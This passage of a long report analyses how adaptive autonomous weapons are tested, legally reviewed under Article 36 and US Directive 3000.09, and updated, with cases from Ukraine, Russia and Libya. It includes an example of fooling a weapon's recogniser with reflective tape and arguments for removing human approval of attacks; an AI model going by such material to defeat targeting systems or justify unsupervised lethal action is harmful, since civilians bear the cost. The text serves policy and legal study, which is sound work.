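Suppose a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one only when the vehicle carries a certain pattern of reflective tape, which happens in one encounter out of 10,000. A test of 2,995 random trials has about a 74% chance of never including that pattern. But an enemy who discovers it could put the tape on every bus in a town, either to make the weapon waste its attacks or to cause an outrage. The failure rate there would rise from one in 10,000 to nearly 100%, without any change in the software.

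Armed forces therefore also use red teams, groups who play the enemy and try to make the weapon fail. A good red team may find the tape in an afternoon. But if a red team finds no weakness, testers cannot calculate a failure rate from that result, since the real enemy may be cleverer or have longer to try. An update may also remove the weakness the red team found and introduce another.

### Regression testing

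After an update, engineers normally do regression testing: they run the new version on the inputs they gave the old one and look for differences. If a recogniser gives different answers on 400 of 100,000 stored recordings, people can examine all 400, which is much less work than starting again.

Regression testing is probably the best way to handle weekly updates. Testers can run the old and new versions on 2,995 recordings drawn at random from the expected conditions of use. If the versions agree on every recording, then, with 95% confidence, they disagree in fewer than one case in 1,000, and the new version's failure rate can exceed the old one's by at most that amount. Replaying the recordings might take minutes, while live trials would take twelve and a half days.

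Testing on stored recordings works best for updates that change little. If the supplier retrained the recogniser because the enemy repainted its trucks, the old recordings show the old paint, and someone has to collect new ones. Recordings are also of limited use for testing tactics. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the stored pictures no longer match what its camera would record.

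With ordinary software, engineers can often repeat only the tests for the part they changed. Retraining a recogniser may alter every number in its network, and the forgetting described earlier can damage skills that nobody meant to change, so it is safer to repeat the whole set of tests.

### Formal verification

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined range, even if that range is infinite. Testing covers only the inputs that people try.

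Verification can work for learned software too. For example, a single unit in a network might compute 2*x* − *y*, where *x* always lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the next step fires whenever the result is above 0.4, it will fire for every permitted input. A verification program calculates ranges like these through the whole network. In a large network, the ranges tend to widen at every layer until they are too wide to prove anything, and methods that keep them narrower can take a very long time to run.

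The bigger obstacle is stating the property to be proved. Engineers can specify that no pixel changes by more than 2% and try to prove that the label of a particular picture stays the same. But they can't express "the picture shows a tank" as a formula over pixels, which is largely why they need a learned recogniser. A proof may therefore establish that small disturbances will not change an answer, but not that the answer was right.

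Retraining changes the numbers in the network, so engineers have to repeat the proof for every new version. A computer may finish the new proof overnight if the network is small. For software that adjusts itself in flight, engineers would have to prove the property for every setting it could reach, which is realistic only if those settings have fixed bounds.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance puts a simple, verified monitor over complex software that remains unproven. While the complex software flies the aircraft, the monitor checks several times a second whether a simple backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe if it took over now. If the backup is about to lose that ability, the monitor switches to it.

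Suppose the patrol drone that crossed into an airfield's airspace needs at most 260 metres to turn round in the strongest wind it may fly in. Its measured position may be wrong by 10 metres, and the monitor takes a fifth of a second to switch, during which the drone covers up to 7 metres. The monitor must therefore take over while the drone is still at least 277 metres from the boundary. If those three figures are right, the drone will stay inside the reserve whatever its evolved flight pattern is.

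This guarantee still holds after an update to the flight pattern, so it is very valuable for software that changes often. But a heavier camera or a new flight controller may lengthen the turn, and then 277 metres is too little. The test record should therefore list the turning distance among its voiding conditions. The backup also needs a safe action to take. A patrol drone can safely turn round, but a weapon in the last second of a dive may have no safe alternative left.

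Like the simple monitors described earlier, this design can keep a weapon within its set area, time limit and number of attacks, but it can't determine whether a target is lawful. That may depend on who is inside a vehicle, whether they are trying to surrender, and how much civilian harm the attack would justify, and nobody has a program for answering these questions that is simple enough for engineers to verify. Adding a second recogniser to check the first doesn't fully solve the problem, because two recognisers with similar training may make the same mistake.

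With a reliable monitor in place, testers can run fewer trials on boundaries and more on target recognition, where trials will be their main evidence.

### How much predictability is enough

A bound such as one in 1,000 is a rough measure of predictability, but someone must still decide whether it is good enough. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a study by Holland Michel in 2020. UNIDIR's announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), said the debate lacked clarity on how to measure or enforce suitable thresholds. Holland Michel asks what level of predictability is appropriate "in any given instance of use", so he was not seeking one number for all weapons. The summary *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* lists standard metrics and testing regimes among his proposals.

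In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues describe predictability as a spectrum. This makes the Red Cross committee's proposal to prohibit unpredictable weapons hard to carry out, because nobody has said where on the spectrum the prohibition would begin. They would judge a weapon by the likelihood and severity of harm together, so a very unpredictable component might be acceptable if it could do almost no damage.

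They add a third criterion, background knowledge, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind an estimate and is especially useful for software that changes. Suppose two weapons each have a claimed failure rate below one in 1,000, based on 2,995 trials. If one weapon's trials used its current software and the other's used a version from four updates ago, the first claim deserves much more trust.

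The more severe an error is, the rarer it must be, and the more testing it takes to show that it is rare enough. A force might tolerate a wasted attack on a decoy once in 100 uses, and 299 clean trials would support that. For an attack on a hospital, it might want a rate below one in 100,000, which would take nearly three and a half years of clean trials. A weapon that changes every month cannot be tested for that long between changes, so the force would have to limit the risk in some other way, probably by keeping the weapon away from hospitals.

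People also disagree about whether good test results are enough, or whether software that nobody can explain is unacceptable however well it performs. The Lieber Institute lists this as an open legal question. *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study by Porter, Bieber and colleagues of how the Pentagon could assure autonomous systems, gives a practical reason to want explanations. Testers of black-box software cannot draw conclusions about situations they have not tried. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 10 tonnes and then 20 can be confident about 15 because she understands steel, but a tester who has tried a recogniser in light rain and heavy rain has less reason to be confident about moderate rain.

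That is a fair argument for preferring software that people can explain when it performs as well as the alternatives. Testing is still useful for software they can't explain, since testers can run it in moderate rain.

### What official bodies have found

In 2016 the Defense Science Board, an expert panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the department's testing methods inadequate for software that learns and adapts. Such software behaves differently as it takes in more data, so nobody can test it exhaustively, and testers often have no single correct answer to compare its output with. The Board wanted testers to evaluate it throughout its life, and thought the Pentagon's strict separation between tests during development and tests under realistic conditions made this harder. It also suggested trying new methods on logistics software first, because experts can readily judge whether a delivery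 plan is good. A Pentagon working group similarly called fully testing autonomous systems "increasingly infeasible".

Later documents suggest that the problem remains. The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board task force that worked on *Design and Acquisition of Software for Defense Systems* to consider the testing of learning systems. The Pentagon's 2024 test manual for AI still leaves out reinforcement learning. The Board's *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) called for modern test facilities and a trained workforce.

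In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the Pentagon's test policies with leading practice in product development. It found them "not fully consistent" with practices such as testing repeatedly and involving testers early, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The findings concern written policy for weapons in general, and individual test teams may do better than the policy requires. But adaptive software needs repeated testing more than anything else.

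The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff of DOT&E, the office that oversees much of this work. DOT&E approves the armed services' test plans for major weapons and reports independently to Congress. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and to end its contractor support within a week. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he described the lost functions as redundant or not required by law and said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

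The office had 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO they were overseeing more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

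Some posts have since been restored. GAO's table of civilian posts by office adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The table gives no reason why its starting figure is lower than 126. DOT&E oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, so the drop does not mean that 92 weapons lost their oversight.

DOT&E rated testing as fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations in the 2025 financial year, which it calls comparable to the previous nine years. But the cuts came only four months before that year ended, and testers had presumably planned much of the work by then. In ten of its 28 evaluation reports, DOT&E did not have enough data from early tests to make a full assessment. It says that testing AI-enabled systems requires expertise in software integration and data analysis, and it plans to study where the cuts have left gaps.

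The employees' warning about undocumented shortfalls is plausible, although they have an obvious interest in a larger office and GAO did not identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts. Someone who oversees twice as many programmes has half as much time for each, and an adaptive weapon needs attention again after every significant update. The loss of senior civilian posts may also have weakened the office in arguments with the services. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO as finding that those posts had put the testing office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

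Congress asked DOT&E to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but the office had not done so by May 2026, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Scanlon also reports that GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly extend the office's authority to "middle tier" programmes, a fast route for buying weapons. DOT&E staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. A service that expects to update a weapon every few weeks would have good reason to choose it.

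## Reviewing legality before use and after each change

Tests can show how often a weapon attacks the wrong object, but a state must still decide whether its armed forces may lawfully use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon prohibited in all circumstances must stay out of service, while one prohibited only in some can enter service with conditions. The reviewer of an adaptive weapon must also decide how much the software may change before the weapon needs a new review, and lawyers disagree about that.

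### The steps of a review

Suppose a state wants to buy a loitering weapon that searches for military vehicles with a camera and attacks them without anyone approving each strike. Article 36 prescribes no procedure, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes the main questions. For this weapon, they are roughly these:

1. Does the duty apply? It does if the weapon is new to this state, even if another state already uses it. The buyer cannot rely on the seller's legal opinion or another state's review.
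2. Does a specific rule prohibit or restrict the weapon? If it carries an incendiary warhead, for example, the treaty rules on incendiary weapons apply.
3. Does a general rule do so? The law prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, for example, and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.
4. Can a commander use it and still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions? Commanders usually make these judgements during an attack. Here the weapon takes over part of the work, so the reviewer has to check whether it makes compliance harder.
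5. If it is lawful only in some circumstances, which conditions would keep it within them?

The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

Lawyers disagree about whether the reviewer must also apply the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. According to a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, reviewers should consider these principles when no existing rule covers a weapon. Buchan thinks the clause only helps interpret other rules. He accepts that the stricter reading would severely constrain weapons that target people autonomously, but finds that states' practice does not support that reading.

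To answer the fourth question, legal reviewers need to understand how developers trained the software, what the tests found and what effects the weapon is likely to have. They will usually need engineers to explain this, perhaps the manufacturer's own. Buchan warns that without a sound technical explanation, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". This slightly understates the value of a long series of trials without failures, though an explanation would help reviewers assess how the weapon might behave in conditions that testers did not try.

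In Buchan's view, the technical experts are responsible for satisfying the reviewer that the weapon is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to restrict the weapon to defensive use or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If no restriction is enough, the reviewer may have to refuse approval.

Conditions of approval can be practical. Buchan imagines an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle to low speed, stable terrain and good weather. For the loitering weapon, the reviewer might approve one attack per flight, in daylight, outside towns and within two hours of launch. The reviewer could also specify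 which software version is covered and list the changes that would end the approval.

### What makes an old weapon new

Article 36 does not define "new". Buchan counts an existing weapon as new if it has undergone a material change. Software that passively defends a state's own networks needs another review if the state modifies it to pursue attackers into their networks. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel does not require another review. British policy seems stricter, since any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review.

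A state that changes only a weapon's software must still consider whether the weapon needs a new review. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, consider a missile's targeting sensor when they review the missile. By the same reasoning, a new recogniser changes the loitering weapon even if the hardware stays the same.

Changing how a system is used can matter as much as changing its code. Pump Court Chambers, a group of barristers, tells arms developers that using the same system in a different environment or against a different class of target may raise the legal questions again. The chambers has an interest in selling early legal advice, but this point is hardly controversial. According to Buchan, a new review is also necessary when the state's obligations under international law change.

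### States outside the protocol

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, including Britain, France, Russia and China. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran are not. Buchan reports that only two states outside the treaty, the United States and Israel, are known to review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind states that have not joined the treaty. Israel calls legal reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but does not say that they are obligatory.

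Membership of the protocol is a poor guide to what a state does in practice. Fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews, and they usually keep the results secret, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a review was careful or just a formality.

US legal reviews cover weapons and weapon systems, but not methods of warfare in general. This could matter if the military starts to use an existing weapon with less human involvement. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" instead of systems in which a person initiates them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A party to the protocol that made such a change might have to review the new method even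 though the weapon was the same.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States requires a senior review of some autonomous weapons in addition to the ordinary legal review. The Pentagon issued the relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it on 25 January 2023, as Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. Three senior officials must approve the weapons it covers before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need.

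The stricter of the directive's two rules on changes is about testing. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) quotes a summary by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, in which "any changes to the system's operating state" would require new testing and evaluation. Sayler gives machine learning as an example of what might cause such a change. The new testing is meant to check that the weapon has kept its safety features and still operates as intended.

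The rule on senior review is looser. Under the 2023 text, which Kwik quotes, an earlier approval does not cover a variant whose algorithms, missions, environments, "intended target sets" or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Such a variant needs a new senior review before formal development and another before fielding.

A retrained recogniser must therefore be tested again, but it needs review by the senior officials only if someone judges the difference substantial. That partly answers the question CSIS raised about retrained models. The testing rule is almost impossible to follow literally for a weapon that learns in use. A weapon that adjusts itself on every flight would need retesting after every flight, and arguably during it.

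The 2023 text may no longer be current. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. On 24 July, Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* about how the Pentagon should revise its definitions, on the grounds that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The order alone does not show whether the Pentagon met the deadline or changed the rules on retesting, so a reviewer should check the directive's date before relying on the wording above.

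### When the weapon learns after approval

The 2019 post on the ICRC's blog makes the sharpest objection to learning in use. If a weapon learns from its environment and this changes how it functions after activation, the earlier legal review in effect "would become invalid upon its deployment", because the commander would be using a different weapon from the one the reviewer approved.

Taken literally, this objection goes too far. Kwik thinks the underlying concern is valid but often overstated, because changing individual numbers in a network does not fundamentally change its behaviour. A reviewer could also approve the learning itself if fixed bounds let engineers show that the weapon would remain lawful at every setting it could reach, but the objection seems right for learning without such bounds.

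If a weapon receives a new frozen version of its software every Monday, people can review each version before they install it, and that version stays unchanged until the next Monday. However, a week may be too short to gather the test evidence they need.

#### Reviews that look ahead

Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield. Many lawyers want to repeat the review while the weapon is in service, but if the review takes place after the weapon has learned new behavior, the weapon may already have carried out an unlawful attack.

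Each review could instead cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything the software might reasonably learn before the next review. Engineers would limit the learning to what the review had covered. The software could still find better ways to do the same task, provided they did not increase the legal risk. For example, it could learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving truck, but not to attack closer to civilians than the reviewer had assumed.

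With weekly reviews, reviewers would need to forecast only a week of learning, which is easier than forecasting a year of it, but they would have only a week to complete each review. If a hundred copies of a weapon learned separately, reviewing each one weekly would take 5,200 reviews a year. Weekly review is probably workable only if the learning is so limited that one review can cover all the copies.

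#### Reviews that stay open

Kwik wants legal reviews of military AI to remain provisional. The state would keep collecting data from the weapon's use and revise its legal assessment when the data showed something new.

Kwik's main example is an invented month-long operation in which autonomous drones kill several civilians because their software misreads a pattern in local clothing. Testers had tried typical clothing from the region, but the error occurs only from a particular angle. Several platoons report similar incidents. These reports provide new information about the drones, but neither the software nor the surroundings have changed, so a rule that reopens the review only after such a change would not apply. Kwik suggests that the state could then bar the drones from regions where people commonly wear such patterns.

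This is an advantage over freezing the software, since frozen software can contain the same fault. But people may have to die before anyone discovers the fault. Kwik accepts that some first accidents may be unavoidable, and that revising the legal review would probably take longer than the month in his example. He also recommends that the units using the weapon monitor it, so that commanders can react sooner.

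With weekly updates, a fault report from week one may not reach the reviewer until the drones are running version four. The reviewer must then check whether version four has the same fault, which is much easier if someone kept version one and its camera footage. Kwik finds it difficult to derive a duty to review weapons after adoption from the wording of Article 36, and he does not claim that the law already requires any of this.

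#### Reviews only after material changes

Buchan wants AI weapons to be reviewed again after each material change, but he rejects the view of some states and scholars that these weapons need continuous review throughout their lives. Australia, by contrast, plans to extend the legal review of autonomous weapons to their in-service use.

Buchan's proposal is the easiest of these to apply to weekly updates. Most updates will probably be routine, so the reviewer can concentrate on the few that are not. But somebody must sort them every week, and Buchan leaves the sorting to case-by-case judgement. Battlefield commanders may sometimes review weapons themselves, but he doubts they will have the technical knowledge to review complex AI.

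Small changes can also add up. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the false-alarm rate starts at 1% and each of twelve weekly updates raises it by 0.1 percentage points. The first update increases the civilian share of flagged vehicles from 34% to 36%, which a reviewer might call immaterial. After the twelfth, the false-alarm rate is 2.2% and the civilian share is 53%. The reviewer should therefore compare each version with the last one that passed a full legal review, rather than with the previous week's version.

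### Three changes to one weapon

Suppose the loitering weapon has its approval, and the supplier now proposes three changes.

| Change | New legal review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Battery management that saves power | No | The weapon attacks the same things, in the same places, for the same length of time |
| A lower recognition threshold | Yes | The weapon will probably attack more civilian vehicles |
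| Fuel tankers as a new target class | Yes | Nobody has yet decided when an attack on a tanker would be lawful |

The battery update is like Buchan's lighter drone. Testers should still check that it does not make the weapon lose power in a dive, but that is ordinary safety testing. If the force wanted to use the saved power to search for three hours instead of two, however, the reviewer would have to look at the duration limit again, because a longer search gives civilians more time to move into the area after the commander has judged it safe.

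The threshold change is harder to judge because it alters a single number, and the supplier may present it as tuning. But more false alarms make the weapon worse at distinguishing civilians from combatants, which is reason enough for a new legal review under Buchan's test. The need for a new senior review under Directive 3000.09 depends on whether someone considers the difference substantial.

Raising the threshold would normally reduce false alarms, so a record of the change and a retest should be enough. If a reviewer insists on a full legal review of every threshold change, up or down, the supplier has a reason not to correct a bad setting.

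The third change may need no new code. If the recogniser can already identify fuel tankers, someone might only add "fuel tanker" to a target list. But military and civilian tankers can look much the same, and burning fuel may harm people nearby. The reviewer has to ask when a tanker is a military objective and whether the weapon can distinguish such tankers from others. Under the directive, changing the target set is one way a variant can fall outside its earlier approval.

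Removing a class that the weapon must avoid can be dangerous, although removing a target class is usually harmless. If an engineer deletes "ambulance" to make the recogniser faster, the software may give an ambulance the nearest remaining label, which could be "army truck". The inventory should therefore list the classes the weapon must avoid as well as those it attacks.

### Two civil models

Regulators of cars and medical devices have also had to deal with changing software. The car safety systems they approve do not learn on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which must be validated, verified and assessed again before its controlled release under UN Regulation No. 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation.

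The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer may submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

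The car model suits a retrained recogniser, because every number in the network may have changed, while the medical model suits a change to the threshold. A legal reviewer could approve any setting above a stated minimum, provided each new setting keeps the false-alarm rate below 1% on recordings that the test officer holds and the supplier has never seen. A setting below the minimum would need a new review. Article 36 does not mention such plans, but it allows conditions on an approval, and a plan like this seems to be one. The reviewer would have more work at the start but less each week.

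Neither model transfers perfectly to war. A hospital can often learn from later tests whether its software made the right diagnosis, but an armed force may never find out who was in a vehicle it destroyed. An enemy, unlike most patients, also tries to deceive the system. A plan based on last month's recordings could become useless once the enemy repaints its trucks, so it should have an expiry date. The FDA is also independent of the companies whose devices it approves, whereas a state that reviews its own weapons is also the customer and may be in a hurry to use them in wartime.

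Any such plan should exclude new target classes. Testing can show that the software recognises tankers, but whether a tanker may be targeted is a legal decision.

### The legal case for learning weapons

Hua (2020) argues in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that learning weapons might one day comply with the law better than weapons that need a person to approve each attack.

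Hua starts from the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. The law requires only what is feasible, and the duty exists to protect civilians, so human approval is valuable only if it helps protect them. It may not help if the machine can process far more information than its supervisor and there are only seconds to decide. The supervisor may trust the machine too much, or may reject a good decision because it looks strange, an error Hua calls "reverse automation bias".

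One example is meant to show how a supervisor's override could lead to more civilian deaths. A weapon selects target X, where ten civilians will die, and a supervisor redirects it to target Y, which looks more lawful. As printed, however, the example has fewer than ten civilians dying at Y, so the supervisor was right to override. The example supports the argument only if more civilians die at Y than at X.

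Hua prefers a test from Alan Schuller, under which a weapon is lawful if people can reasonably predict that it will comply with the law. Nobody then has to approve its individual attacks. Hua would add a duty to make compliance as likely as feasible, for example by programming the weapon to minimise civilian harm. Developers should also test the weapon with different operators, since people are another source of unpredictability. Hua rejects requiring a human legal judgement before each attack. Hua also rejects a proposal from the lawyer Peter Margulies, under which the weapon would request human review in riskier places such as cities and people could override it at any time.

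According to the ICRC post, however, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions inherently require human control. Hua replies that it is far from clear that they require any minimum level of control. The Kabul strike somewhat supports Hua's doubts about supervision, since people with hours of live video still attacked the wrong car. If a weapon were shown to kill fewer civilians without individual approval, insisting on approval would be hard to defend on humanitarian grounds.

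But no weapon has been shown to do this, and Hua's main technical example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that became better than any human at the board game Go by playing against itself. In Go, both players see the whole board, and the rules determine who has won. A weapon would need a score for civilian harm, and often nobody knows how many civilians were in a building, even after an attack. AlphaGo Zero also finished learning before its matches, so it is better evidence for training software and then freezing it than for letting a weapon learn in use.

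Schuller's test also leaves the reviewer to establish that lawful behaviour is reasonably predictable. For a weapon that keeps learning, this includes the behaviour of software that does not exist yet. If nobody will approve the individual attacks, the legal review may be the last time a lawyer examines the weapon before it kills someone. A state that accepts Hua's argument should therefore be more reluctant to allow an update without a legal review.

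## Managing software updates during a war

In peacetime, the supplier, the test officer and the legal reviewer can largely decide when a weapon's software changes. In a war, the enemy also influences the timing, because it can jam the weapon, hide from it or build decoys. Ukraine's military says that battlefield technology changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. Few of the tests and reviews described so far would fit comfortably into that time.

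### Drones that finish an attack without a link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are remotely piloted, and jamming tends to defeat them at the end of the flight. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut the radio link within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about eleven seconds, so a pilot may fly for twenty minutes and lose control just before impact.

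Ukrainian companies sell small modules that take over for those seconds. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and switches on the lock. The software then steers the drone to the selected point, even if the target is moving. If the link still works, the pilot can still make small corrections. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) also describes drones that people fly by hand until software guides the last stretch.

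Because a person chose the particular target, such a drone is no more an autonomous weapon than a cruise missile is. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up. The pilot's choice may also depend on the software. Radio Svoboda's Мартищенко (Martyshchenko), in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes someone who is delighted that the AI can detect a target a kilometre away and put a square around it when the user may not see it. A pilot who attacks on that basis is relying on the software to identify the target.

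An army can keep a human pilot in control despite jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. These drones have no radio signal to jam, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, as Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*.

Russia has also changed how its weapons navigate, without giving them new kinds of target. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Geran long-range drones can now navigate by comparing camera pictures with stored map imagery. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attribute the improvement to modernised satellite navigation.

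### Weapons that may choose their own targets

The V2U, a Russian loitering munition, is the best candidate in this war for an autonomous weapon of the newer kind. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded it as a fully autonomous system and keeps modifying it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer capable of running recognition software but no equipment that would let an operator control them. The drones seemed to select targets independently and to coordinate by visual markings.

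The missing radio equipment is the strongest part of this evidence because it would rule out approval during the flight. Someone could still have chosen a target before launch and loaded its position or picture. The reported behaviour makes this less likely, but an observer on the ground cannot see what a crew loaded.

Other accounts conflict. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote later in 2026, says both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said that both sides were in the early stages of combat-testing software that picks its own target, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*, from June 2026. In August, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that every system then deployed kept significant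 human involvement, especially in choosing targets, according to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Both men could be right if a weapon under test does not count as deployed. By November, Ukrainian intelligence had reported Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*.

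Much of this information comes from Ukrainian officials and people who work with them. They can examine the wreckage, but they also have a reason to present Russian weapons as indiscriminate.

#### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A disputed case from Libya shows how little such accounts can prove. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones, and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys there a year earlier. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". News organisations around the world took this to be the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people.

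The panel had not established that. It listed remotely piloted aircraft, the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions together without saying what each had done. It described how people had programmed the weapons, but not which mode a Kargu-2 was in during any particular attack, and it did not identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone could not attack unless an operator chose the target, but STM had a commercial interest in saying so, and its denial proves little either. To settle the matter, an investigator would need the drone's log and a record of what the operator saw and pressed, and probably only the operator's side ever had those.

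*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes a case with better physical evidence. Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with unencrypted recognition software that they could still read. Such code could show which objects the drone was looking for, which is more than anyone published about Libya. But it could not by itself rule out that a pilot had marked the target before the link dropped.

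### The claimed hit rates

According to CSIS's March 2025 study, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, AI guidance over the last stretch of an attack is supposed to raise the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The gain would be smaller for highly skilled pilots. The same study puts their success rate without AI at 30–50%, so the software would roughly double it. Ukrainian forces also count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, which may mean hitting a tank but not its weak spot.

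Few drones had this guidance when people made these claims. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, or 0.5% of the drones it bought that year. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. If units gave the scarce modules to their best pilots, some of the improvement may have come from the pilots' skill.

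Auterion, an American-German company, supplied Ukraine with 33,000 AI strike kits in 2025, according to CNews' *Западные военные БПЛА на ИИ станут обучать на украинских боевых данных* (2026). Its chief executive claims that drones fitted with the kits cannot be jammed and can follow a moving target from up to a kilometre away.

All these figures measure hits on whatever the pilot or the software selected, which is their main problem for a legal reviewer. None of the claims includes a rate of attacks on the wrong object.

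### Who retrains the software, and how often

Much of the work in Ukraine began with a group of volunteers called Avengers, now part of the defence ministry. In 2022 they labelled footage from roadside cameras and used it to train software to recognise Russian vehicles. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine, their vehicles stopped driving freely past the cameras, and the software became much less useful although nobody had changed it. The team moved on to drone footage, which looked quite different.

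Avengers now sets rules for labelling and lets approved manufacturers train their own software on selected footage inside a protected system. The ministry opened similar access to allies in March 2026, offering millions of labelled images and constantly updated datasets, according to TechRider's *Ucraina oferă aliaților date de pe front pentru dezvoltarea dronelor*. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting software on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war, according to Hale (2026) in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. So the people who retrain a weapon may work in another country and never meet the unit that uses it.

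Public accounts describe retraining as frequent, but they don't give a reliable interval for any weapon. The nearest figure is for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects approaching drones and missiles. Its team needs about a week to record enough of a new type's sound, then retrains the software and updates every station remotely. Retraining a weapon's recogniser ought to take longer, because its mistakes can do more harm than a false alarm from a microphone, which usually wastes a few minutes of somebody's attention.

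No fielded weapon is publicly confirmed to learn during a mission. The closest claim again concerns the V2U. Beskrestnov said in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 of them a day and training their AI in the process, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). He could have meant that the drones learn in flight, but more likely engineers study the flights and retrain the software afterwards. Anything a one-way drone learns is lost when it explodes, unless the drone transmits it first. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes current software as comparing camera pictures with examples that people loaded beforehand. An army with a weapon that learned in flight would probably keep it secret, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that none exists.

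### The update cycle

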